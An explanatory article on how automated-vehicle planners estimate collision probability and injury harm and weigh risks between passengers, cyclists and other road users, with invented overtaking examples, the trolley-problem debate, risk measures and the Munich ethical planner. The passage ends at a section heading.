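# How autonomous systems represent and trade off risks to human life, with automated driving as the main case

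## How driving decisions distribute risk between people

An automated vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least within set conditions such as a mapped city district. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in parts of California and China. Like any car, an AV endangers its own passengers, the occupants of other cars, and vulnerable road users (people without a protective shell, such as pedestrians and cyclists). How much danger each person faces depends partly on things software can't control, such as rain or whether a pedestrian has been drinking, and partly on the vehicle's speed, the gap it leaves and its position in the lane. Human drivers choose the speed, gap and position out of habit, hardly noticing that they do, while an AV's software calculates them. Because every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, one engineering decision affects everyone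 who shares the road with the fleet.

### From sensors to a trajectory

A typical AV's software works in stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects: a cyclist ahead, a parked van, a shape at the kerb that is probably a pedestrian. Each entry carries some uncertainty about the object's type and exact position. Prediction then estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible futures, such as the pedestrian staying put or stepping into the road, with a probability for each.

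The planner, the part of the software that selects what the vehicle does next, works from these predictions. It generates many candidate trajectories, each a path with speeds for the next few seconds. It scores them with a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for whatever the designers want to avoid, such as closeness to other road users, harsh braking or delay. Each penalty has a weight that sets how much it counts. The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest score, the steering and brakes carry it out, and the cycle repeats with new data a fraction of a second later. Some developers train a single neural network to do most of this in one step. Nobody then writes down weights for the penalties, although the network's behaviour still implies some.

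A Google patent shows one way a planner can score risks. In its example, a truck blocks an AV's view, and the AV could make a small manoeuvre to see more, at some risk. The planner multiplies the probability of each mishap by a "risk magnitude". According to the cycling news site road.cc, the patent puts contact with the truck at 5,000, a head-on crash with another car at 20,000 and a collision with a pedestrian at 100,000. Google chose these figures only to illustrate the method, but any such figures set an exchange rate, which is how much of one good a system gives up for a unit of another. Here, a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian counts as much as a five-in-a-million chance of a head-on crash. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, discuss several such Google and Waymo patents and note that the patents leave open who sets the magnitudes and how.

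Another patent they describe concerns lane position. An AV between a truck and a small car can protect its own passengers by moving away from the truck, even if this brings it closer to the small car. This shifts some risk from the AV's passengers to the people in the small car, even when no one crashes or breaks a rule. Speed also shifts risk between people. Himmelreich (2018), in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, points out that any car going faster than walking pace can hit a child who runs into the road at the last second. Walking pace is far too slow for practical travel, so every usable speed puts people near the road at some risk for the sake of the passengers' mobility.

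### An invented overtaking manoeuvre

This example and its numbers are invented. An AV with one passenger follows a cyclist on a two-lane road while a car with one occupant approaches from the other direction. The planner compares three trajectories. *Wait* keeps the AV behind the cyclist until the car has passed, which delays the AV by 20 seconds. *Wide overtake* gives the cyclist room but takes the AV into the oncoming lane. *Close overtake* keeps the AV clear of the oncoming car but takes it close to the cyclist.

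Harm here means the estimated severity of one person's injury in a given collision, on a scale from 0 to 1. A collision with the cyclist does harm of 0.5 to the cyclist and 0.01 to the AV's passenger. A head-on collision does harm of 0.3 to each of the two car occupants. A person's risk on a given trajectory is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do to them. If two kinds of collision threaten the same person, their risk is the sum of the two products. The passenger's risk in the Wide overtake is therefore 2 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.22 per million manoeuvres.

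| Trajectory | Collisions with cyclist, per million | Head-on collisions, per million | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Risk to oncoming driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wide overtake | 2 | 4 | 1.22 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Close overtake | 6 | 0 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 0 |

Both overtakes lead to six collisions per million, so a planner that only minimised the number of collisions would have no reason to prefer either. However, the cyclist bears nearly all of the risk in the Close overtake, while the passenger bears the largest share in the Wide overtake. CNRS News, a magazine of the French national research centre, distinguishes between absolute risk, which is the probability that an accident happens, and relative risk, which is how much of the danger falls on oneself, compared with others, if it does. The two overtakes have the same absolute risk but very different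 relative risks. Waiting leaves everyone at least as safe as either overtake would, but the risk figures alone cannot determine whether it is worth 20 seconds each time.

### The dispute over dilemmas

Most public discussion of AV ethics has been about dilemmas, cases in which every available action will probably harm someone. The model is the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think that the driver may steer onto the other track, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. The philosophical problem is to explain the difference. In 2014 Jason Millar adapted the idea to AVs with the tunnel problem. A child trips and falls at the mouth of a narrow mountain tunnel, and the vehicle must either hit the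 child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar asked both what the car should do and who should have the authority to decide. Surveys soon followed. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that people approve of AVs that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good but would rather ride in ones that do not.

Engineers have tended to consider the trolley problem beside the point. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports a video interview in which David Twohig, a former director at the robotaxi company Waymo, said that journalists and philosophers discuss the problem but engineers do not, because they design the car never to get into such a situation or react too late. Zenzic, a British organisation for self-driving transport, has gone further and warned that an obsession with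 trolley problems could undermine the safety gains the technology promises.

Twohig's position is hard to fault as a design goal, but it is weaker as a prediction because an AV does not control the people around it. A bus can swerve into its lane on a bridge, forcing it to hit either the bus or the parapet. Real vehicles have also sometimes failed to react in time. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. But that crash also partly supports Twohig's position, because it involved no choice between victims.

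Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, strengthens the engineers' view by arguing that a car in such a dilemma should brake in a straight line, whoever is in front. The obstacle is by definition within the car's stopping distance, so any swerve that could avoid it must be sharp for the speed. A sharp swerve under hard braking risks loss of control, which in a crowded street is worse than a controlled stop. To know that swerving was still better, the car would need detailed information about its surroundings that its sensors are unlikely to supply. The argument covers a well-maintained car and obstacles that are not moving vehicles, and Davnall accepts that further vehicles complicate matters. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues for a similar rule based on the distribution of moral and legal responsibility. Under this rule,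 an AV should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others.

Even if hard braking settles most emergencies, it gives no guidance on how much room to leave a cyclist when nothing has yet gone wrong. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, describe this limitation using the machine-ethics concept of an *implicit* ethical agent, a machine whose designers constrain it to avoid bad outcomes such as crashes. Such a machine has no explicit ethics, so it has no basis for choosing between kinds of harm when every trajectory is likely to end in casualties. The overtaking example suggests that this problem arises well before that point, at a collision risk of six in a million.

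Several philosophers have also criticized the trolley comparison. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, restates objections that he and Jilles Smids made in 2016. In a trolley case everyone knows what each action will lead to, whereas people who program an AV have to work with probabilities and harms of unknown size. Trolley cases also set aside questions of responsibility, which are inescapable after a real crash. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm have added that people in traffic are not all equally innocent, and that someone whose recklessness created the danger may be liable to bear more of it. Himmelreich objects on political grounds that people disagree about moral principles, so a society needs a fair compromise on how its cars should drive, which a private verdict on a thought experiment does not provide.

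Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, answers these critics but concedes a good deal to them. He argues that trolley cases would be relevant even if no AV ever met one, just as the ideal gas law is useful for real gases although no gas is ideal. Simplified cases help identify which features of an act bear on whether it is permissible. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an AV brakes, the crowd will die. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, the motorcyclist will die instead. If only the amount of harm mattered, the AV would be obliged to ram the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks that this demands too much, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

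His reply on risk needs a little notation. The AV does not know which of several possible worlds, ω₁ to ωₙ, is the actual one; in the simplest case the pedestrian steps out in one world and stays on the kerb in the other. It has a degree of belief cr(ωᵢ) in each world, and a utility function u gives a moral value to the outcome xᵢ that an action would have there. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

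cr(ω₁)·u(x₁) + cr(ω₂)·u(x₂) + … + cr(ωₙ)·u(xₙ)

Trolley cases contain no uncertainty, so we can learn nothing from them about the credence function, cr. Keeling argues that they can help us work out what belongs in the utility function, u, which has to be specified before anyone can calculate an expected utility.

The main question is whether anyone can work out u before considering risk. Davnall, following Barbara Fried, argues that they cannot. A city that builds a stadium accepts a small chance that a construction worker will die. When its planners debate how much to spend on safety, they consider the risk and the outcome together, without first asking how many deaths a season of matches is worth. Driving seems similar. Nearly everyone would say that a car may not kill a cyclist to save its passenger 20 seconds, but letting cars pass cyclists at all means accepting some risk of death in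 exchange for saved time. An intuition about a certain death therefore can't be turned into a judgment about a six-in-a-million risk just by multiplying by the probability. Keeling's argument still holds as a claim about which factors matter. If doing harm is morally different from allowing it, a planner that ignores the difference omits a relevant factor.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Keeling agrees that algorithms which take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions will not work, because they require knowledge that an AV will not have and rely on explicit rules, whereas engineers use neural networks. He also agrees that a solution needs broad public acceptance. He denies only that acceptance is enough, since the public could endorse an immoral rule.

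### Small risks over millions of trips

Nyholm credits Noah Goodall with independently reaching the same doubts about the trolley problem in 2016. Goodall proposed risk management instead. He reasoned that because software repeats the same behaviour, such as a set following distance or lane position, any imbalance in the risk it creates will lead to an imbalance in actual crashes over enough trips. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan use this idea to defend the dilemma. Krügel and Uhl summarise it under the name "statistical trolleys", meaning that if a traffic situation occurs a million times, some collisions become unavoidable in the aggregate, however unlikely each one was.

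The invented overtaking case shows how close the resemblance is. One AV that makes one Close overtake will almost certainly hurt nobody, but a fleet that makes ten million of them will hit about 60 cyclists. If its engineers switch the fleet to the Wide overtake, it will hit only about 20 cyclists, but the change will cause about 40 head-on collisions between cars. The engineers can know this in advance, though not who will be affected, which illustrates Himmelreich's general point that "Algorithms become policy".

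Still, a policy of this kind differs from a trolley problem at scale in two ways. First, Krügel and Uhl object that the statistical reading neglects a possible trade-off between the frequency and severity of collisions, since one driving style may cause more crashes but milder ones. Second, nobody on the tracks in the trolley case benefits from the tram, whereas in the overtaking case the passenger saves 20 seconds and the cyclist, who bears most of the risk of the Close overtake, saves no time.

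### Where values enter

The table of risks does not determine which trajectory to choose, and building it already required some value judgements. One is the harm scale, which rates the cyclist's injury at 0.5 and the passenger's at 0.01, and so treats fifty such injuries to passengers as equal to one to a cyclist. Medical data can inform those numbers, but deciding how many bruises are as bad as a broken pelvis also requires a value judgement.

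Someone must also decide how to combine the risks to different people. A planner can add them up with explicit weights, as one from researchers in Munich does, or give priority to whoever is worst off, among other options. Krügel and Uhl use an example to show that even a commitment to saving lives does not determine how to combine the risks. One option carries a one-in-two chance that one person dies, and the other carries a one-in-three chance that two people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 for the first option and about 0.67 for the second, so a planner that minimises expected deaths chooses the first, while one that minimises the chance of any death chooses the second.

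Designers may also set a maximum acceptable risk, which is another judgement. The planner may pick a trajectory above this limit only if it has no better option. A limit of 2 per million for any one person would exclude the Close overtake but allow the Wide one. A limit of 1.1 per million would exclude both, so the AV would always wait behind the cyclist.

An AV can also learn values from its training data that nobody chose. Engineers can use machine learning to make an AV imitate human drivers, who do not treat everyone alike. Himmelreich cites research from Portland in which twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians at crosswalks as passed white ones, and the Black pedestrians waited a third longer to cross. A planner that learned to yield from those drivers could reproduce the difference even with no reference to race in its code.

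## Estimating who could be hurt, how badly and how probably

The overtaking example used given collision probabilities and harms, but a real planner has to calculate both. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe one way to do this in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, using an open-source planner they built at the Technical University of Munich. As in the example, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm.

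### From predicted positions to a collision probability

For every other road user and every moment of the next few seconds, the Munich planner's neural network gives a most likely position and a bivariate normal distribution around it. One can picture the distribution as a hill over a map of the road, highest where the cyclist will most likely be and falling away on all sides. The planner knows where the AV would be at that moment on a given trajectory, and roughly how large both parties are. The collision probability is the part of the hill's volume that lies over positions where the two outlines would overlap:

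P(collision at time t) = ∫ p(x) dx, over all positions x at which the outlines overlap

The integral is awkward to compute for rectangles that can also turn. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, cover each vehicle with a row of circles, because two circles overlap whenever their centres are closer than the sum of their radii. They then integrate over relative position and heading.

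*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses a faster method. It first checks whether boxes drawn around the AV and the other road user would overlap if the other followed the most likely path. If the boxes stay apart, the collision probability is zero. If they overlap, the method calculates the Mahalanobis distance D between the AV and the other road user's predicted position, which is measured in units of the prediction's spread. A chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom then gives a collision probability of e^(−D²/2). This saves computing time, but an AV that plans to pass a cyclist with half a metre to spare gets a collision probability of exactly zero, even though the danger of a close pass lies in the less likely paths.

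Even with the full integral, the estimated collision probability depends heavily on the spread of the predicted position. Suppose that a trajectory leaves 1.1 metres between the AV and a cyclist, and that the cyclist's sideways position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. A collision then requires a swerve of 4.4 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 5 in a million. If the standard deviation is 30 centimetres, the probability is about 120 in a million. An AV that has observed a rider for a few seconds can hardly distinguish between these two standard deviations, and a swerve around a pothole may not follow a normal distribution.

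Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network as the Munich planner and found that it often gave physically impossible predictions, which were also overconfident, particularly for the first moments. Overconfidence makes the predicted spread of positions too narrow, so a close pass looks safer than it is. Whenever a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with a simple extrapolation of speed and turning rate.

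### From a collision to an injury

Accident researchers commonly measure the severity of a crash by Δv ("delta-v"), the change in velocity that a road user undergoes in the collision. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes it as the best available measure where there is no sophisticated crash-test equipment. Planners like it because they can calculate it in advance from the conservation of momentum. If two bodies stick together on impact, they end up with a common velocity. As *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) sets out, each one's Δv is then the closing speed multiplied by the other's share of the combined mass. Geisslinger and colleagues use a version that works for any angle:

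Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two road users, v_A and v_B their speeds, and α the angle of the collision. The square root is the closing speed. A logistic curve then turns Δv into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The curve is S-shaped, staying near 0 for gentle impacts, then climbing steeply and levelling off near 1. The term c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government database of road crashes, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They measure harm as the probability of an injury graded MAIS3+ on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which runs from 1 for minor injuries to 5 for life-threatening ones. MAIS3+ covers grade 3 and above,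 including death, so a harm of 0.5 means roughly a one-in-two chance of a serious injury or worse.

Suppose a 1,710-kilogram AV is travelling at 50 km/h when a cyclist riding at 20 km/h swerves into its path at an angle of 20 degrees. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. The closing speed is √(50² + 20² − 2·50·20·cos 20°), or about 32 km/h. Because the AV has 95 per cent of the combined mass, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 30 km/h and the AV's by 1.6 km/h.

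Geisslinger and colleagues do not print their coefficients, so the ones here are invented: c₁ = 0.1 and c_area = 0 for everyone, c₀ = 3 for cyclists and c₀ = 4.8 for people in cars. The cyclist's harm is then 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 3)) = 0.5, and the passenger's is 1 / (1 + e^(4.8 − 0.16)), or about 0.01. A head-on crash between two equally heavy cars, each doing 40 km/h, gives both occupants a Δv of 40 km/h and a harm of about 0.3. All three harm values match those in the overtaking example.

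If the AV passes at 30 km/h instead of 50, the closing speed falls to about 13 km/h and the cyclist's harm to 0.15. Slowing down therefore reduces the harm by more than two thirds, even if a collision remains just as likely. The AV's mass hardly matters to the cyclist. Doubling it adds less than 1 km/h to the cyclist's Δv, because the AV already has nearly all the combined mass. Mass matters much more in the head-on crash, where an AV twice as heavy as the other car reduces its own passenger's harm from 0.3 to about 0.1 and raises the other driver's to about 0.6. A company that orders heavier vehicles therefore shifts harm from its customers to other drivers before its planner compares any trajectories.

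### Value judgements inside the estimate

Geisslinger and colleagues decline to decide whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. Their harm measure counts both as MAIS3+ injuries. If two collisions carry the same chance of a MAIS3+ injury, the planner therefore rates them as equally harmful, even if one is much more likely to kill.

*EPSM* (2025), which proposes a metric for how safely an AV perceives its surroundings, does rank death highest. A collision that is more likely than not to be fatal scores between 0.8 and 1. One that is more likely than not to cause a MAIS3+ injury scores from 0.2 up to 0.8, and MAIS2+ injuries score at most 0.2. But a car crash with a 30 per cent chance of a MAIS3+ injury falls below the more-likely-than-not cut-off, so it can't score above 0.2, although its harm in the Munich model is 0.3. That may be acceptable for grading perception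 errors, but it would suit a planner badly, since planners mostly deal with small chances of serious injury.

The Munich model also leaves out age, sex and quality of life, which Geisslinger and colleagues present as a way to meet the requirements of ethics committees and the law in many countries. Applying the same formula to everyone does not guarantee them the same protection. *VLM-VPI* (2026) describes a system that uses age. It multiplies a safety factor by 1.4 for children and 1.2 for older people, so that the vehicle reacts to them earlier. In tests with a uniform factor of 1, the vehicle came within two seconds of a collision 10 times with children, 11 times with older people and twice with other adults. The higher factors reduced these conflicts to 4 with children and 5 with older people. The counts are far too small to establish the size of the effect, but they show how a designer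 could use age to give more protection to people at greater risk without claiming that their lives are worth more. The objection to using age is strongest when it lowers someone's protection, and none of these factors is below 1.

The harm estimate excludes property damage. Geisslinger and colleagues hold that personal injury must clearly take priority over property damage. Few people would dispute that, but it would still allow property damage to decide between options with equal risk of injury.

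The last judgement concerns time. A trajectory lasts several seconds and has a different risk at each moment, but the Munich planner keeps only the highest one:

R(trajectory) = max over time of p · H

Adding up the probabilities for each moment would count a single collision twice if the AV would be touching the cyclist at two successive moments. The true probability of a collision at some point lies between the highest momentary probability and the sum of all of them, so a planner that takes the maximum always uses the lowest possible value. An AV that rides beside a cyclist for five seconds gets the same risk as one that passes at the same distance in one second, so the risk estimate does not favor finishing the pass quickly. Li and Okhrin also use the maximum, whereas Tolksdorf and colleagues use a weighted sum of the momentary risks.

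### People detected late or not at all

All of these calculations assume that the AV has detected the person. Geisslinger and colleagues model only the uncertainty of prediction, not errors in detecting and locating people. The planner assigns no risk to someone missing from its list of objects, because that person has no predicted positions. If a person is detected late, the AV has less distance in which to brake. An AV travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 14 metres to stop, so it just avoids a pedestrian if it starts braking 14 metres away. If detection takes another half second, it hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h, however much weight its cost function gives to pedestrians.

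Pedestrian detectors miss some groups of people more often than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on four collections of street images with about 20,000 labels for age, 16,000 for gender and 3,500 for skin tone. The detectors missed children much more often than adults, with a gap of 20.14 per cent between the shares missed. The gaps for gender and skin tone were only 1.19 and 0.44 per cent, but at night the detectors missed significantly more women than men. The skin-tone result comes from a single American collection because the European images showed too few dark-skinned people.

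More recently, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how posture affects detection by running eight detectors on 194,909 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at finding people seen from the side, with parallel legs or with straight elbows. The first two matter for safety because someone seen from the side is typically crossing the vehicle's path, and someone with parallel legs is typically standing still, perhaps at the kerb. Hidden legs caused more misses than a hidden head or upper body, and parked cars often hide pedestrians' legs. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which detection was 2.8 per cent less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. Together with the small average gap that Li and colleagues found, this suggests that skin tone affects detection mainly in low light.

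How many people a detector misses also depends on a threshold that engineers choose. The detector attaches a confidence score to each detection, and the system discards those below the threshold. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the miss rate from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent for the detector Cascade R-CNN, and from 7.2 to 60.6 per cent for another, ALFNet. A lower threshold lets the system detect more people but also produces more false detections, for which the AV may brake needlessly. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore trading pedestrians' safety against a smooth ride before the planner evaluates any trajectory. Better detectors ease this conflict. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people overall and had the smallest differences between groups.

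*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) points out that unequal detection can make some social groups less safe than others. The size of the detection gap on real roads is uncertain because both sets of tests used still images and research detectors. A working AV can combine many frames with radar and laser data, so it may find a person whom a detector missed in one picture. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that any bias in the risk model automatically carries over into their planner's ethical decisions.

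### Whose uncertainty and whose injury

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the AV's information, which Tolksdorf and colleagues think is incomplete. For example, an AV may overtake a slower car through that car's blind spot and cut in front of it. The AV tracks the car closely, so it estimates that the manoeuvre is low-risk, but the people in the car may not know that the AV is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate two risks for each pair of road users: the risk to the AV, given its uncertainty about the other road user, and the risk to the other road user, given that person's uncertainty about the AV.

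They argue that the two can also differ in severity, for instance when a car hits a truck, and that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. The criticism about severity seems inconsistent with the Munich formula, which gives a car and a cyclist different values of Δv and uses different curves for them. The criticism about uncertainty is correct, because the Munich planner considers uncertainty only from the AV's side.

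To find out whether the difference matters, they ran a planner in 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recorded highway traffic. An *egoistic* setting minimised only the AV's risk, an *altruistic* one only the risk to others, and a *collective* one the average of the two. They repeated the altruistic and collective runs with low, moderate and high uncertainty about what the AV would do. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the AV's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered each other road user's by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk cost, because it put the AV at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

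The settings also changed how the AV drove. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic AV turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective one stopped to let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective AV accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its motion well, and otherwise slowed down and merged behind them.

The percentages refer to the planner's own risk scores, not to injuries, and a planner designed to minimise a score can be expected to do well on it. Four fifths of the scenarios were of one type. The simulated road users also follow fixed paths and never react to the AV, which particularly weakens this experiment because a driver's uncertainty about an AV is dangerous largely because surprised drivers brake or swerve. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, using one factor for everybody in a scenario, because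 models of how people predict an AV are still at an early stage. They also applied the change of perspective only partly to speed, and expect that a full change would make the risks more unequal. The experiment gives good reason for a planner to account for what others can see, but the size of the benefit on real roads is unknown.

### Averages and bad cases

Multiplying probability by harm gives an average, which can hide a small number of very dangerous cases. The average is one example of a risk measure, a method for turning a range of possible outcomes into one number. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) defines several risk measures for planners that rank their rules by priority. Let f be the cost of a trajectory, which takes the value f₁ with probability p₁, f₂ with probability p₂ and so on, depending on circumstances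 that the planner does not know, and let α be a level such as 0.99.

- Expected value: E[f] = p₁·f₁ + p₂·f₂ + … + pₙ·fₙ
- Worst case: the largest fᵢ whose probability is above zero
- Value at risk (VaR): VaR_α(f) = the smallest d for which Pr(f ≤ d) ≥ α
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): CVaR_α(f) = the minimum over β of β + E[max(f − β, 0)] / (1 − α)

With α = 0.99, VaR is the cost that the planner will not exceed in at least 99 per cent of cases. CVaR is the average cost in the worst 1 per cent. The formula for CVaR starts with VaR and adds the average amount by which the costs in that worst 1 per cent exceed it.

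To show the difference, the overtaking example needs one more invented fact, which is that 1 per cent of cyclists are unsteady and the AV can't tell which ones. A Close overtake leads to 1 collision per million with steady cyclists and 501 per million with unsteady ones. A Wide overtake leads to 1.5 and 51.5 respectively. The averages are still 6 and 2 per million, and the Wide overtake still causes 4 head-on collisions per million with either type of cyclist. Each collision with a cyclist does a total harm of 0.51 to the two people involved, and each head-on collision does 0.6. The total harm per million overtakes of a steady cyclist is therefore 0.51 for Close and 3.17 for Wide. For an unsteady cyclist, it is 255.5 for Close and 28.7 for Wide.

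| Risk measure | Close overtake, total harm per million | Wide overtake, total harm per million | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3.06 | 3.42 | Close |
| Worst case | 255.5 | 28.7 | Wide |
| VaR at 99 per cent | 0.51 | 3.17 | Close |
| CVaR, worst 1 per cent | 255.5 | 28.7 | Wide |

Expected value is easiest to defend for a large fleet whose probabilities are reliable. Over millions of passes, it determines the fleet's total harm, and choosing by any other measure means accepting more total harm in exchange for something else. Here the Close overtake has the lower expected harm, by about a tenth. But it exposes unsteady cyclists, who may well include children and beginners, to about 500 times the danger that steady ones face. Someone who cares about how risk is distributed could reasonably give up that reduction in expected harm.

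A worst-case rule makes sense when nobody knows the probabilities and the list of cases is short and realistic. Without such a list, it gives no useful guidance, because almost any movement could conceivably end in a death. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the "freezing robot problem", in which a machine that accepts no residual risk can't move at all. The rule also treats rare and common disasters alike. Under it, waiting behind the cyclist is no better than passing closely, because the most severe possible collision is the same in both cases.

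VaR has a more serious defect here. The unsteady cyclists make up exactly 1 per cent, so VaR at 99 per cent leaves them out and favours the Close overtake. At 99.5 per cent it includes them and favours the Wide one. Wongpiromsarn notes that VaR ignores how severe the costs beyond its threshold are, and that it is not in general subadditive, which means the VaR of two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two manoeuvres each have an independent 0.6 per cent chance of causing harm. Each has a VaR of zero at 99 per cent, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 1.2 per cent, so the pair has a VaR above zero. An engineer who assessed manoeuvres one at a time could approve every one and still end up with an unacceptable total risk. VaR is defensible for technical margins, such as a braking distance that should suffice in 99 per cent of stops, provided that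 something else deals with the remaining 1 per cent.

CVaR suits cases in which a small group bears most of the danger and there is enough data to estimate that danger. In the example, the Wide overtake does better on CVaR for any worst share up to about 86 per cent, so the result does not depend on choosing 1 per cent. But CVaR relies on the least certain numbers. To calculate it, engineers have to know that unsteady cyclists have 501 collisions per million rather than 50, and they will have seen few such cyclists.

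The result also depends on how f is defined. In the table, f is the expected harm for a given kind of cyclist, so the bad cases are unsteady cyclists. If f is instead the harm that actually occurs on a single pass, collisions are so rare that all of them fit into the worst 1 per cent of passes, along with many passes on which nothing happens. CVaR is then 100 times the average, at 306 per million for the Close overtake and 342 for the Wide one, so the Close overtake again ranks better. A developer that reports that its planner "uses CVaR" has therefore disclosed very little unless it also specifies which uncertainty the measure covers.

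Better perception would protect these cyclists better than any choice of measure. If the AV could recognise an unsteady rider, even a planner that compared only averages would use the Close overtake for steady cyclists and the Wide one for unsteady ones. The average total harm would fall from 3.06 to 0.79 per million.

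## Combining several people's risks in one weighted cost

A planner that only adds up everyone's expected harm ignores who bears it. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), Geisslinger and four co-authors proposed a cost function that also includes equal treatment and the position of the worst-off. The Munich planner, which Geisslinger and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, adds responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. Later work often starts from this approach or argues against it. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) includes cost functions that combine several ethical considerations in its list of recent proposals. Tolksdorf and colleagues developed their collective planner partly as a criticism of the Munich planner.

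### From many trajectories to one

The planner starts from a route and describes every position by its distance along the route and its sideways offset from it. It picks several target offsets and target speeds for two seconds ahead, then generates a candidate trajectory for each combination by fitting a smooth curve from the AV's present state to that target. Geisslinger (2024) reports in his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, that longer horizons increased computing time without significantly improving the planning. But an AV travels only about 28 metres in two seconds at 50 km/h, which is less than a full overtake, so the planner would evaluate such a manoeuvre in pieces, whereas the overtaking example treats it as one decision.

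Next, the planner calculates each person's risk on each trajectory and sorts the trajectories into four validity levels, from lowest to highest:

- physically invalid, such as a turn too sharp for the speed
- invalid because the planned path itself leads to a collision
- invalid because the risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk
- valid

It considers only the highest level that contains any trajectories, which ensures that it always has something to choose from, even when every option is bad. At that level it picks the trajectory with the lowest total cost:

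J_total = J_Risk + J_Comfort + J_Mobility, if valid trajectories exist

J_total = J_Risk, otherwise

In an emergency, therefore, delay and hard braking no longer count. In ordinary driving they do, each with its own weight.

### Total risk, equality and the worst-off

For n people with risks R₁ to Rₙ and harms H₁ to Hₙ, J_Risk contains these three terms:

- Total risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
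- Equality: J_E = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people, divided by the number of pairs
- Worst-off: J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ ≥ 1

Geisslinger and colleagues call the total-risk term the Bayes principle and describe it as utilitarian, because smaller risks to others can outweigh a larger risk to one person. The equality term should keep the planner from achieving a low total by putting one person at exceptionally high risk. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the worst-off term to the philosopher John Rawls and call it the maximin principle. It depends only on the greatest possible harm, whatever its probability.

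The overtaking example gives these values, before any division by the number of people or pairs. The first three rows are per million manoeuvres.

| Measure | Wait | Wide overtake | Close overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.51 | 3.42 | 3.06 |
| Sum of pairwise differences in risk | 1.0 | 0.44 | 6.0 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.5 | 1.22 | 3.0 |
| Greatest harm if a collision happens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

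Of the two overtakes, the Close one is better on total risk, while the Wide one is better on equality and on the highest individual risk. They differ by 0.12 in total risk (J_B) and by 1.85 in the equality term (J_E), so the planner takes the Wide overtake once the weight on equality reaches only about 6.5 per cent of the weight on total risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of people so that the terms keep the same range in a crowd as on an empty road. This cannot change which trajectory has the lowest total risk, but it does change how much risk counts relative to delay. Suppose the AV also detects 27 people standing safely on the pavement. J_B for the Close overtake falls from 1.02 to 0.10 per million, and J_E falls about as much, while the delay term for 20 seconds of waiting stays the same. The planner would then be more likely to pass a cyclist closely on a busy street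 than on a deserted one, although the cyclist is in the same danger.

### Levelling down

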